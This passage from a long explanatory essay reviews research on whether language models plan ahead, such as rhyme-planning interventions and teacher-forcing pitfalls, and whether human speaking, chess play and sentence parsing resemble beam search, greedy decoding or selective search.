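In all four models, a simple classifier could extract information about the coming rhyme from the model's state at the newline. But only Gemma-3-27B used that information, while the others kept relying on the first line's last word. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another.

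Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?* and called implicit planning universal. They tried to change the rhyme by adjusting the network's state at the end of the first line. Adjusting the state at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but this would also happen in a model that merely looks back at that word when choosing the rhyme. Adjusting it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

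The researchers got better evidence from a different test, in which they removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered a couplet towards a new rhyme, its second line led to that rhyme about as often. The words in the middle of the line must therefore have made the rhyme somewhat more likely.

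Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that Qwen-3 looks ahead when writing rhyming couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the new second line led up to that rhyme no better than the old one did. They kept the altered first line in place during this check, and its influence on the last word could have hidden a weak effect. In a few couplets, features for a specific word became active shortly before the model wrote it, and these features could produce short phrases such as "in the night".

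In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) studied two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Interventions at the newline had no effect. An intervention just before the rhyming word raised Gemma's probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%, but by then the rhyme was the next token, so choosing it required no look-ahead.

Size alone doesn't explain which models plan a whole line, since Llama-3.1-70B did not use the newline and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did. Within a model family, though, signs of planning usually grew with size. None of these studies examined the leading models of 2026, which may plan more.

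### Alternatives inside the network

Rhyme is a special case because it makes a distant word unusually predictable. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's classifiers became less accurate with each token of distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This supports the LessWrong discussion's comparison with weather forecasting, at least for exact words. A network could still represent the topic or structure of what follows.

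Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also found that how far ahead a model looks depends on the task. They compressed a network's internal states into a small set of codes, then measured how much information the codes before an answer contained about later codes. On tasks that required looking further ahead, the earlier states contained information about tokens well beyond the next one. When only local grammar mattered, the information was mostly about the next token.

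They also found that the states preserved information about correct continuations the model did not write. Of these findings, this one most resembles an internal beam, but *Before the Choice* (2026) explains why it needn't involve search. The network may have worked out where each alternative leads, or it may only have encoded relations in its surroundings. A network that represents a maze contains every route through it, even if it never compares two of them. The tool that reads the internal states may also have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself. A stronger test would be to alter an unchosen route inside the network and check whether the choice changes.

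### False first steps

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) proposes that models plan worst at the start of a response. A prompt written by a person differs from the text a model produces, so the model's early predictions are uncertain and rely more on general expectations from training. As the model writes more, its plan should become steadier and more accurate.

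In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote lists of random guesses at people's heights. Each model produced 69 lists of 60 numbers with greedy decoding, starting from a different height each time. The researchers tried to predict later numbers from each model's internal states. Predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved over the course of a list, until they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between lists for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

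This fits the theory, but repetition is a simpler explanation. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, and a repetitive list is easy to predict whether or not the model has a plan. Hanna and Ameisen similarly point out that when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its future tokens are easy to read from its internal state, although the task requires no planning.

The second experiment had a known right answer, because the models had to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Llama's first number was usually shifted from the true mean towards about −30. With a true mean of 10, for example, its first number averaged −1.9, although later numbers settled close to the true mean. When the researchers then showed the model only the 64 numbers it had written, the first number of its new continuation averaged 9.4.

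Other cases were less clear. Switching to the model's own numbers significantly changed Llama's first number for five of the seven means tested, moving it closer to the true mean for three and further away for two. None of Qwen's seven changes was significant. A biased first number also doesn't necessarily reflect a plan, since the model may have estimated the distribution badly. Yan and colleagues note that ordinary prose may behave differently from lists of numbers.

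### When training doesn't teach the first step

In standard training, called teacher forcing, a model predicts each token of a correct text after seeing all the correct tokens before it. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, showed that this can fail to teach a model to look ahead. They designed a simple path-finding task that two kinds of network, a transformer and a newer design called Mamba, failed to learn with teacher forcing.

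A junction like the one in Pipis and colleagues' task, with five branches of ten steps each, shows how this can happen. The hard part is choosing the right branch. Once the training text has shown the first step, the model can predict the tokens for the other nine without looking ahead, by following the connections one at a time. Learning those nine doesn't teach it how to choose the first, so when it has to write the route itself, it can only guess the branch.

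This differs from the more familiar criticism that errors build up during decoding. As Nagarajan and Bachmann point out, that criticism assumes the model has learned to predict the next token accurately. Here, the model never learns to accurately predict the most important token, the one at the junction.

The two problems need different remedies. Sampling less randomly can reduce errors that build up during decoding, but it can't help a model pick the right branch if it gives all five the same probability. Beam search with $k = 5$ could keep every branch, but it would favour the right one only if the model gave the wrong ones a lower probability when they missed the goal. A program could try all five and check where they end, but three such junctions in a row would give 125 routes.

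Teacherless training addresses the cause by replacing the correct tokens with dummy tokens and having the model predict several tokens in advance, so it can't use the first step of the route to work out the rest. Nagarajan and Bachmann give preliminary evidence for this method. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that training on several future tokens only modestly reduced the tendency to focus on the next token.

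It can also make next-token predictions worse. *LightMTP* (2026) measures this as an "anticipation cost", the loss in next-token accuracy divided by the gain in predicting later tokens. For the best version of its method, this ratio was about a hundredth of what it was for two alternatives, including one from DeepSeek. These results concern how much information about the future the network's states contain. The rhyming experiments showed that the network may not use that information.

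Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may lead to stronger planning than teacher forcing does, but they didn't test this. With teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own text, so it has to continue from its mistakes.

### Search written out as text

A model can also look ahead by writing out possible steps in its chain of thought. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might start with 13 − 4 = 9, which leaves 9, 9 and 10. These can't make 24, so the model can write that the attempt has failed, return to the original numbers and try 10 − 4 = 6. That leaves 6, 9 and 13, and it can then reach 24 with 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24.

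The decoding procedure still never revises a token, so the failed attempt remains in the text, but the model can reject it and continue from a different point. Beam search extends several texts together, one token at a time, and can't return to one it has dropped. A model writing a chain of thought follows one path at a time, and it can drop one idea after a single step and pursue another for hundreds. This resembles the depth-first search that Yao and colleagues used on crosswords, although there a separate program controlled the backtracking.

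Backtracking saves the most work when solutions are long. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at the eighth step and the model backtracks immediately, it has to rewrite three steps, while a new attempt takes ten. A chain also records what has already failed. At a junction with five equally likely branches, a model that never repeats a failed one finds the right branch in three tries on average, and always within five. Five independent attempts find it only 67% of the time. Real models use this record imperfectly, though. Gu and colleagues found that later solutions stayed close to earlier ones.

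In Qin and Alvarez-Melis's experiment, backtracking did better than parallel attempts on Sudoku but worse on CountDown. The length of the solutions may be part of the reason. A Sudoku puzzle can have dozens of empty cells, and one wrong digit can make the rest wrong, so starting again wastes a lot of work. A CountDown solution takes only a few equations, so a new attempt takes little work.

Backtracking also requires the model to detect its errors. If it misses one, everything it writes afterwards may build on that error, while a separate attempt might avoid it.

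## Do people speak, plan and solve problems the way beam search does?

A person working on a puzzle can return to an idea they gave up ten minutes earlier. A model that writes out its reasoning can do this too, but beam search can't. This is one of several reasons to think that beam search is an unnatural model of human thought. The argument has four premises:

1. People do not keep a fixed number of alternatives in mind, each fully worded up to the same point.
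2. They do not develop their alternatives in step, adding one word to each before adding a second to any.
3. They go back to options they have abandoned.
4. They judge ideas by whether they serve a goal, not by how probable the wording is.

The premise about goals is the easiest to answer because it concerns the scoring rather than the search. Beam search also judges partial solutions by a goal when a verifier ranks them. The other premises concern the search itself, and testing them requires evidence about how people think. That evidence may differ between speaking, where the next word is due within a fraction of a second, and solving a problem, which can take hours.

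### How far ahead do speakers plan?

In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) had 96 students add pairs of two-digit numbers. Some said only the sum, some said the sum followed by "is the answer", and some said "The answer is" and then the sum. Students who opened with "The answer is" could have started talking immediately and done the arithmetic while saying those three words.

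On sums without carrying, all three groups of students waited about 2.3 seconds before speaking. A hard units column delayed the start by about 0.27 seconds and a hard tens column by about 0.20 seconds, whichever sentence they used. The students had apparently worked out the whole sum before they said anything. The problem disappeared from the screen as soon as they spoke, which gave them a reason to finish it first.

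In a second experiment, the problem stayed on the screen, but a loud beep sounded if a student hadn't started speaking within a limit of 2 to 4 seconds. On the same kind of sum, 50 students began after only 0.63 seconds and still got 96% right. They did part of the arithmetic while talking. The words "The answer is" took longer to say when either column was hard, and the average sentence grew from 1.23 to 1.77 seconds. A hard units column still delayed the start, but by only 0.03 seconds. Ferreira and Swets concluded that people can plan while they speak, and that speakers strategically control how much they do so.

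Beam search lacks this flexibility because it does the same amount of work per token whatever the deadline, and it can't safely release a token until all the surviving texts share it. But each sum had only one right answer, so the experiments measured how far ahead people plan, not how many alternatives they consider.

Ferreira and Swets also describe a 1998 experiment by Brysbaert, Noel and Fias that found people planning closer to one word at a time. French speakers, who say the tens before the units, as in "twenty-five", started 56 milliseconds sooner when adding 21 + 4 than when adding 4 + 21. Dutch speakers, who say the units first, started 51 milliseconds sooner with 4 + 21. Each group seemed to begin with the part of the answer it would say first. When both groups typed their answers instead, the difference between the languages disappeared.

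In *What the eyes say about speaking*, Griffin and Bock (2000) tracked people's eye movements to study what they attended to while describing pictures of simple events. Speakers began looking at each thing less than a second before naming it, and they looked at things in the order they named them. Their first looks, however, resembled those of people who only had to understand the event. This suggests that speakers quickly grasped who was doing what to whom, used that to choose a subject, and then found the words one after another.

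*Scope of Message Planning* (Konopka, 2025) tested how much that early grasp includes by tracking the eyes of 51 students as they described pictures, such as one of a tailor cutting a dress. Some pictures contained a second dress, so the speaker had to specify "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". English speakers can delay this decision because the dress comes at the end of the sentence. Yet the second dress already affected where they looked between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the picture appeared, more than a second before they began to speak. In Konopka's statistical model, it lowered the odds that they were looking at the tailor by about 45%.

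A busier picture could explain part of that difference, but speakers rarely looked at the other dress this early. When the description needed a longer phrase such as "with sleeves", speakers also tended to keep looking at the tailor as the description got longer, apparently putting off the difficult part. Konopka concluded that the early plan includes rough information about the last item in the sentence, such as the need to distinguish it from another, but not the distinguishing details.

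Ferreira and Swets also describe a 1996 experiment by Meyer in which speakers heard a distracting word just as they were about to describe a picture. A word related in meaning to either noun in their sentence delayed them, but a word related in sound interfered only if it sounded like the first noun. The speakers had apparently retrieved the meanings of both nouns but the sound of only the first.

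Speakers therefore seem to plan meaning further ahead than wording. Beam search works only with tokens, and each of its partial texts has every token up to a certain point and none after it. In this respect speakers are more like Claude 3.5 Haiku when it chose a rhyme before writing the line.

### Do several words compete before a speaker chooses one?

A speaker might still consider several wordings at once. Psychologists often study this by asking people to name a pictured object, such as a chair, while ignoring a word printed on the picture. People usually take longer if the word is related in meaning, such as "couch", than if it is unrelated. One explanation is that the two words compete, so the brain takes longer to settle on "chair" when "couch" is also active.

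Oppenheim and Balatsou (2019), in *Lexical competition on demand*, describe a rival account, in which evidence for each word builds up until one word reaches a threshold. The speaker says that word, and the strength of the others does not affect how long this takes. On this account, the slower naming must have another cause, such as the time it takes to set aside the printed word. Korko, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Do words compete as we speak?*, reviewed 117 studies of the task and could not settle the matter. Some variations of the task had given contradictory results, and some of the most reliable effects fitted both accounts.

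Even clear proof that words compete when people speak would not be evidence that people use beam search. "Chair" and "couch" are alternatives for one position in a sentence, like two tokens in a next-token distribution, and greedy decoding also compares such alternatives. Beam search differs because it keeps two or more beginnings of a sentence and extends each of them.

Research on word order comes closer to testing this. Ferreira and Swets cite a 1998 study in which Stallings, MacDonald and O'Seaghdha examined sentences that allow two orders, such as "Mary introduced the new neighbor to Bill" and "Mary introduced to Bill the new neighbor". Speakers started later when they used an order that was unusual for the verb, which Ferreira and Swets take as a sign that both structures were active and competing. If so, speakers were considering two alternatives for a whole phrase, but the delay doesn't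 show that they had fully worded either one.

In a 1996 study by Victor Ferreira, having two possible word orders made speaking easier. People built sentences starting with "I gave" or "I donated". "Gave" can be followed by either "the toys to the children" or "the children the toys", while "donated" allows only the first order. People did better with "gave". If speakers had to develop both orders and compare them, the extra option should have slowed them down. A simpler explanation is that they put whichever noun came to mind first into the next available place.

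### Do people return to options they have dropped?

The best-known evidence on planning comes from chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. A player would follow one line for several moves, return to the starting position, try another move, and often come back to the first one and search it more deeply. De Groot called this progressive deepening. The players did not examine their candidate moves level by level.

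In the toy model, a player who thought this way could set C aside, find A and B disappointing, and then go back to C and discover Cy. Beam search with $k = 2$ drops C at the first step, so it never finds Cy.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, collected similar think-aloud records for their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. In one of their puzzles, each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver can start in the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 with 1 to carry. In the next column, L + L + 1 ends in R, so R is odd. In the left-hand column, 5 + G gives R with nothing to carry, so R is more than 5 and must be 7 or 9.

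There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining nine digits to the other nine letters, but these deductions don't require trying any of them. When solvers could deduce nothing more, they guessed a digit, worked out the consequences, and went back if they reached a contradiction. Newell and Simon drew each record as a graph of what the solver knew at each moment, which clearly shows the returns to earlier points.

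However, think-aloud records are biased toward showing sequential thought, because people can say only one thing at a time. Someone who weighed four moves at once would still have to report them one after another. The records are therefore good evidence that people return to abandoned options, but weaker evidence that they never consider several together.

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by inferring plans from the moves people made. Participants played a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The researchers fitted a search program to these moves, and the program also predicted how long players took and where they looked. It uses best-first search, which always extends the most promising line of play. It also discards moves that look much worse than the best one and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board, as people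 do.

With this program, the researchers estimated that experienced players plan further ahead than beginners. De Groot had found little difference in depth between grandmasters and strong amateurs, but all the players he compared were good. A program that predicts people's moves need not work as their minds do, and a different search might have fitted nearly as well. Still, this program does not extend its alternatives in step, and it prunes them as Harpy did rather than keeping a fixed number.

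People also prune in ways that depend little on how an option ranks. In a 2012 experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues, participants planned routes through a small network in which each move won or lost money. They tended to stop evaluating a route as soon as it led to a large loss, even when the best route went through that loss. Suppose one route loses 70 and then wins 140, and another wins 20 twice. The first route gains 70 overall and the second gains 40, but someone who stops at the loss will choose the second.

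Beam search with $k = 1$ would make the same mistake, since it keeps only the route that is ahead after one move. The resemblance is only partial, because beam search drops a route only when at least $k$ others are ahead of it. If every route began with a large loss, beam search would still keep exploring $k$ of them, while a person put off by the losses might not explore any further.

### Narrowing the options instead of searching

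*Reasoning is not search*, a LessWrong essay, argues that human reasoning contains very little search of any kind, even in chess. It goes move by move through an online game that its author played as Black. Black was behind in material and short of time, but had two pieces aimed at the pawn in front of the white king. White was about to block the attack with a bishop, so Black had to move a rook out of the way immediately. Most rook moves would have let White give check with the queen and then bring the bishop across. Black chose one of the three that didn't, a rook sacrifice that led to checkmate a few forcing moves later.

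The author thinks this meant finding constraints on the next move and then a move that met them all. The constraints can come from outside the board, such as the time left on the clock or the opponent's style. People can handle problems that are too large to search by narrowing the options until hardly any are left. The essay quotes Russell and Norvig, who write in their standard AI textbook that programs that work with constraints can often solve far larger problems than general search can. The deductions in the DONALD puzzle also narrow the options this way.

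This is one player's memory of one game from a couple of months before, and the reasoning may have been less tidy than the player remembers. The constraints also seem to depend on looking ahead. To know that most rook moves allow a check followed by a block, the player had to imagine White's next two moves. The game is better evidence that people search only a few lines, chosen for a reason, than that they don't search at all.

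A critic replied to the essay that search need not be large either. Chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once one reply shows it is worse than an alternative already found. With 30 possible moves at every turn, there are 729 million ways to play the next six moves. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about 54,000 of the resulting positions. The critic argued that good enough intuitions about which moves to try first leave little of the tree to search.

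The author, who had programmed alpha-beta pruning, answered that such programs still search orders of magnitude more than people do. People exploit structure specific to the problem, and perhaps new to them, while the program prunes by the same rule in every position. The numbers support this reply, since nobody examines 54,000 positions before a move. But the critic is right that examining few options doesn't rule out search. Neither side was defending beam search, which can discard the best option, whereas alpha-beta pruning discards only moves that can't change the result.

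### What people share with a beam

Meister and colleagues take the opposite view and call beam search "a cognitively motivated search heuristic" because its output, like human language, tends to spread surprisal evenly. But evenly spread surprisal is a property of the text and doesn't show whether a beam produced it. They also point out that top-k and top-p sampling make surprisal more even by excluding improbable tokens. Those methods produce a single text without comparing it with others. The psychological theory behind the argument also describes which wording speakers prefer, not how they find it.

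A better argument for the resemblance is that people, like beam search, have limited memory and must discard most options unexamined. De Groot's players considered a handful of moves out of dozens, and Huys's participants stopped considering whole branches of the decision tree. Someone who thinks of three ways to start a letter, crosses out two and continues with the third is doing something like a short beam search.

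But limited memory is also a reason not to use a beam, which has to store several partial texts at once. A chess player who returns to the starting position can rebuild a line from the board instead of remembering it. Progressive deepening repeats some work this way, so it suits someone with limited memory and time to spare. A computer can more easily use beam search, which takes more memory to avoid the repetition.

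Beam search can also be changed to work more like human thinking. It can judge partial solutions by a goal, vary how many it keeps, as Harpy did, and develop some further than others. If it can also return to partial solutions it has dropped, none of the four premises counts against it. But it is then a general search with pruning, much like the program that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to their players, and no longer beam search. Evidence that people search selectively therefore supports that wider family of methods, not beam search in particular.

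### Is greedy decoding any closer?

Greedy decoding follows a single path, as a speaker does, and needs no memory for alternatives. Unlike a speaker, however, it never revises. In Konopka's experiment, speakers sometimes forgot to specify which of two objects they meant and then corrected themselves, as in "The man kicked the fence… the bigger fence". Speakers can't take back the first words, so this is closer to a model correcting itself in its chain of thought than to a decoding procedure that deletes a token.

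People also don't choose the most predictable word each time. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 assigns much lower probability to human text than to greedy text. People might still be picking the word they find most probable, with probabilities that differ from GPT-2's, but that would require them to be good at predicting words.

In *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2024) had people guess the next token of web pages. After each guess, people saw the right token and guessed the next one. An earlier write-up by the team, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reports that 60 people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 49% right on the same text. A model with only 125 million parameters did better than everyone except one person, who had made just 70 guesses.

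Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26% and 32%, and some of the players were motivated researchers. Goldstein and colleagues had earlier found a similar result using the transcript of a spoken story, on which a group of 50 people scored 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated the probabilities that people give to tokens. Players saw two possible next tokens and stated how likely each was to be the real one. They did worse than a toy model with two layers. This result is less reliable than the one from the simple guessing game, because players could choose from only 11 ratios, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally poor at stating probabilities.

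People nonetheless wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. The researchers' explanation is that predicting text requires knowing all the ways it might continue, including trivial habits of style, while writing well requires finding only one good way. If people wrote by predicting the next token and taking the most probable one, they should write worse than a small language model does, but they don't. The experiment only tested how well people predict strangers' words, and a speaker who already knows what they want to say can surely predict their own words better. But in that case the speaker's goal mostly determines the words, as in the fourth premise.

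Some neuroscientists think that the brain learns largely by predicting what its senses will report next. If they are right, people learn much as language models do, but they don't necessarily choose words the same way. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a system trained by prediction need not think in predictions. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but a person doing arithmetic thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction. The essay makes the same point about language models, whose networks contain complex mechanisms even for simple tasks such as deciding where to break a line.

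Working through a problem step by step also looks like following one path, but greedy decoding can be a poor way to do it. Prystawski, Li and Goodman, in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that people and models both reason in steps because their experience is local. They often see A together with B, and B together with C, but rarely A with C. To judge how likely C is given A, they have to go through B:

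$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose that when A is true, B has a probability of 0.6, and that C has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.2 if B is false. The probability of C given A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A greedy reasoner would assume that B is true, since that is more likely than not, and answer 0.9. A reasoner who sampled B several times and averaged the results would come close to 0.62.

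Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on small language models. Each model learned from a million examples drawn from a network of 100 true-or-false variables, but never saw certain pairs of variables together. When each training example covered only a few neighbouring variables, the models estimated the relationships between those pairs better by writing out the variables in between and averaging ten samples than by answering directly. The experiment did not include people, so the part of the hypothesis about human reasoning remains a suggestion.

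### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compares how long people and reasoning models spend on the same questions. It builds on a 2025 study in which de Varda and colleagues found that the length of a model's chain of thought tracks human response times on seven kinds of task.

Arthur used questions about the best explanation for an event. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something look like part of the act. The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the phone is the better answer. Such questions have no formal structure that a model could use to estimate their difficulty. Each of 120 people answered 40 questions from a set of 160, and they got 79% right on average.

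With greedy decoding, all seven reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought for the questions that took people longer. After controlling for question length, the correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. Even the highest correlation leaves most of the variation in people's response times unexplained. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20, which was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33.

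People and models also tended to fail on the same questions. People correctly answered 82.5% of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of those it got wrong, slightly worse than a coin toss.

Arthur then ran three of the models repeatedly at the temperatures their developers recommend and averaged the length of the chains of thought for each question.

| Model | Correlation, one greedy run | Correlation, average of sampled runs | Sampled runs |
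|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.37 (not a significant change) | 10 |

Arthur mentions that sampling may be closer to human thought than greedy decoding is, but considers reduced noise the more likely reason for the increase. Suppose half of the variation in the length of a single run reflects how hard the question is, and the rest is noise. A correlation that would be 0.58 without noise then drops to 0.41. Averaging 25 independent runs removes nearly all the noise and raises it to 0.57. The increase for GPT-OSS-20B is about this size, so averaging alone could explain it. Comparing the greedy run with single sampled runs would be a fairer test of the two decoding methods.

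Randomness doesn't always help, either. At a temperature of 2, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B fell to 0.22, even after averaging 25 runs.

Several psychologists have criticised the earlier study by de Varda and colleagues. Dujmović, and separately Vankov and colleagues, doubt that such correlations show that people and models reason by similar processes, and Hu questions whether the length of a chain of thought measures effort. Arthur replies that the claim is about shared patterns of difficulty, not shared mechanisms. On Arthur's reading, the results can't show which of beam search, greedy decoding and sampling is the best model of thought, because a hard question can take longer under almost any procedure.

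## Do readers and listeners keep several interpretations at once?

Researchers have seriously proposed beam search as a model of one mental process, understanding sentences. Much of the evidence comes from garden path sentences, which lead people to an interpretation that a later word rules out. One example is "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef". Most readers first assume that the girl is giving food to the lamb. At "was", they have to revise this and realise that someone served lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" after "girl" removes the ambiguity.

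Psychologists often measure the difficulty with self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word and a computer records the time between presses. In a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, sentences of this type slowed readers by more than 300 milliseconds compared with unambiguous versions. The delay covers three words, starting with the one that resolves the ambiguity.

### One interpretation or several?

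A parse is an analysis of how the words of a sentence fit together grammatically. On a serial account, a reader builds one parse at a time. If a new word doesn't fit, the reader has to build a different parse, a process psychologists call reanalysis. On a parallel account, the reader keeps several parses at once and ranks them. A sentence is hard if the right parse ranks low or the reader has already dropped it.

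Surprisal theory, in its standard form, is fully parallel. It holds that the time a word takes to process rises in proportion to its surprisal, and that readers take every possible parse into account. The probability of the next word $w$ is an average over the parses $s$ of the words so far, weighted by how probable each parse is:

$$P(w) = \sum_{s} P(w \mid s)\, P(s).$$

Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", the interpretation in which the girl does the feeding has a probability of 0.98, and the one in which she is fed has 0.02. Suppose "was" has a probability of 0.0001 under the first interpretation and 0.2 under the second. A reader who keeps both gives "was" a probability of about 0.0041, or 7.9 bits of surprisal. A reader who has dropped the second gives it 0.0001, or 13.3 bits. In an unambiguous version of the sentence, which allows only the second interpretation, "was" has 2.3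 bits. The ambiguity adds 5.6 bits for the first reader and 11.0 for the second, so in theory, keeping fewer interpretations makes garden paths harder.

### Dropping the improbable interpretations

In *A Probabilistic Model of Lexical and Syntactic Access and Disambiguation*, Jurafsky (1995) proposed that people understand sentences with a beam search. At the time, psychologists had good evidence that people briefly consider several meanings of an ambiguous word, but most still assumed that people build only one parse of a sentence, partly because a serial account easily explains garden paths. Jurafsky argued that a parallel account explains them too, if people drop any interpretation much less probable than the best one.

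The best-known garden path sentence is "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which someone raced the horse past the barn and it fell. Jurafsky estimated the probability of each interpretation from how often verbs take an object and how often each grammatical rule applies. "Raced" has no object 92% of the time, as in the interpretation that readers prefer. The right interpretation needs "raced" to have an object (0.08) and also needs a rule that attaches a description to a noun (0.14). The preferred interpretation is therefore more probable by a factor of

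$$\frac{0.92}{0.08 \times 0.14} \approx 82.$$

"The bird found in the room died" has the same grammar, but people understand it easily. "Found" usually takes an object, and Jurafsky calculated a ratio of only 3.7.

| Sentence | Ratio of best interpretation to the other | Sign that people drop the other |
|---|---|---|
| The complex houses married and single students and their families | 267 | Yes |
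| The horse raced past the barn fell | 82 | Yes |
| The district attorney found out which church the reporter asked anxiously about | 5.6 | Yes |
| The warehouse fires a dozen employees each year | 3.8 | No |
| The bird found in the room died | 3.7 | No |

Any cut-off ratio between 3.8 and 5.6 fits these examples, and Jurafsky chose to drop interpretations less than about a fifth as probable as the best one. Like Harpy's beam, this one uses a probability ratio instead of a fixed number $k$, so the number of interpretations it keeps varies from sentence to sentence.

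The cut-off is based on the same few sentences that it explains. The calculations are also not quite consistent, because the ratio for "found" includes two grammatical probabilities, 0.48 and 0.92, that the ratio for "raced" leaves out. If both ratios included them, the ratio for "raced" would fall to 43, which would not change the model's prediction. If neither did, the ratio for "found" would rise to 7.1, and the model would wrongly predict a garden path.

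Jurafsky also acknowledged that the model treats difficulty as all or nothing, because in it people either keep the right interpretation or drop it. The model therefore can't explain why some garden-path sentences are harder than others.

### Looking for a beam in brain recordings

Hale, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search*, tested whether a parser that uses beam search could predict brain activity. They recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 33 people as they listened to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

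Their parser was a recurrent neural network grammar, which generates a sentence and its parse together. At each step it opens a phrase, closes a phrase or adds a word. Ordinary beam search works badly here because any particular word is much less probable than opening or closing a phrase, so parses that keep adding structure would push out those that move on to the next word. The researchers therefore used word-synchronous beam search, which ranks only the parses that have reached the next word, once there are enough of them.

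The researchers tested six beam widths from 100 to 1,000. The width limits how many parses the search keeps while it works from one word to the next. Only a tenth as many, 10 to 100, carry over once it reaches the next word. At each width, they calculated four measures for every word and checked whether any of them predicted the brain signals.

| Measure | Beam widths with a significant result |
|---|---|
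| Surprisal, from the parses kept | 100, 200, 400 |
| Search steps needed to reach the next word | 200, 400, 600 |
| Uncertainty about which parse is right | 600 |
| Change in that uncertainty | 400 |
| Surprisal from a plain language model | None (it uses no beam) |

Surprisal predicted a signal at the front of the head about 250 milliseconds after a word began. The number of search steps predicted a later signal, at about 600 milliseconds, which resembled a wave that earlier studies had linked to grammar.

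Some of the eight significant results could be chance, since four measures at six widths make 24 combinations, and about one in twenty would pass by luck. But the two main effects also passed a stricter follow-up test that first accounted for the plain language model's surprisal. The plain model's failure to predict brain activity is weaker evidence, because the model had learned from only about 25,000 words, the rest of the same book, and surprisal from larger language models does predict brain activity.

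The experiment supports a parser that builds grammatical structure, but it doesn't show that people keep several parses, because Hale and colleagues never tested a parser that keeps only one. Franzluebbers, Dunagan and colleagues (2024), in *Multipath parsing in the brain*, compared the two kinds of parser using brain scans of people listening to an audiobook. They found evidence in both English and Chinese that people keep more than one parse at a time.

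### How few parses are enough?

A beam of 100 parses seems like a lot for a person to keep in mind. The number a parser needs depends partly on how early it predicts the sentence's structure. Before reading the first word of "My friend's sister's dog barked", a top-down parser has to predict how many phrases will be nested inside one another, so it needs many parses to cover the possibilities. A left-corner parser predicts a phrase only after reading its first word, so it can work with fewer parses.

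*Modeling Human Sentence Processing with Left-Corner Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Yoshida, Noji and Oseki, 2021) compared the two on Japanese, which nests phrases this way much more than English does. The study used eye-tracking data for 218 sentences and the same range of beam widths as Hale and colleagues. The left-corner parser predicted reading times better than the top-down parser did, and both did better than a plain language model. The top-down parser improved only as its beam widened. The left-corner parser did well at every width, though even its narrowest beam kept 10 parses per word.

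They also counted how many parses Jurafsky's rule would keep. With cut-offs of 3.8 and 5.6, the average was between three and six. If people prune by that rule, they usually keep only a handful of parses at once.

### Beam width against reading times

The most thorough test of whether a limited beam explains garden paths is by Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* They used the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected from 2,000 people, covering three kinds of garden path:

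- "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", where someone served lamb to the girl.
- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", where "the lamb" begins a new clause.
- "The girl found the lamb remained calm", where she found *that* it remained calm.

The first kind slows people down the most and the third the least.

Language models predict that these sentences are hard, but greatly underestimate how hard. For sentences of the first kind, the ambiguity adds about 4 bits to GPT-2's surprisal over the three critical words. In ordinary sentences, reading time rises by about 2 milliseconds per bit, so surprisal theory predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, but the real delay is nearly 40 times as long.

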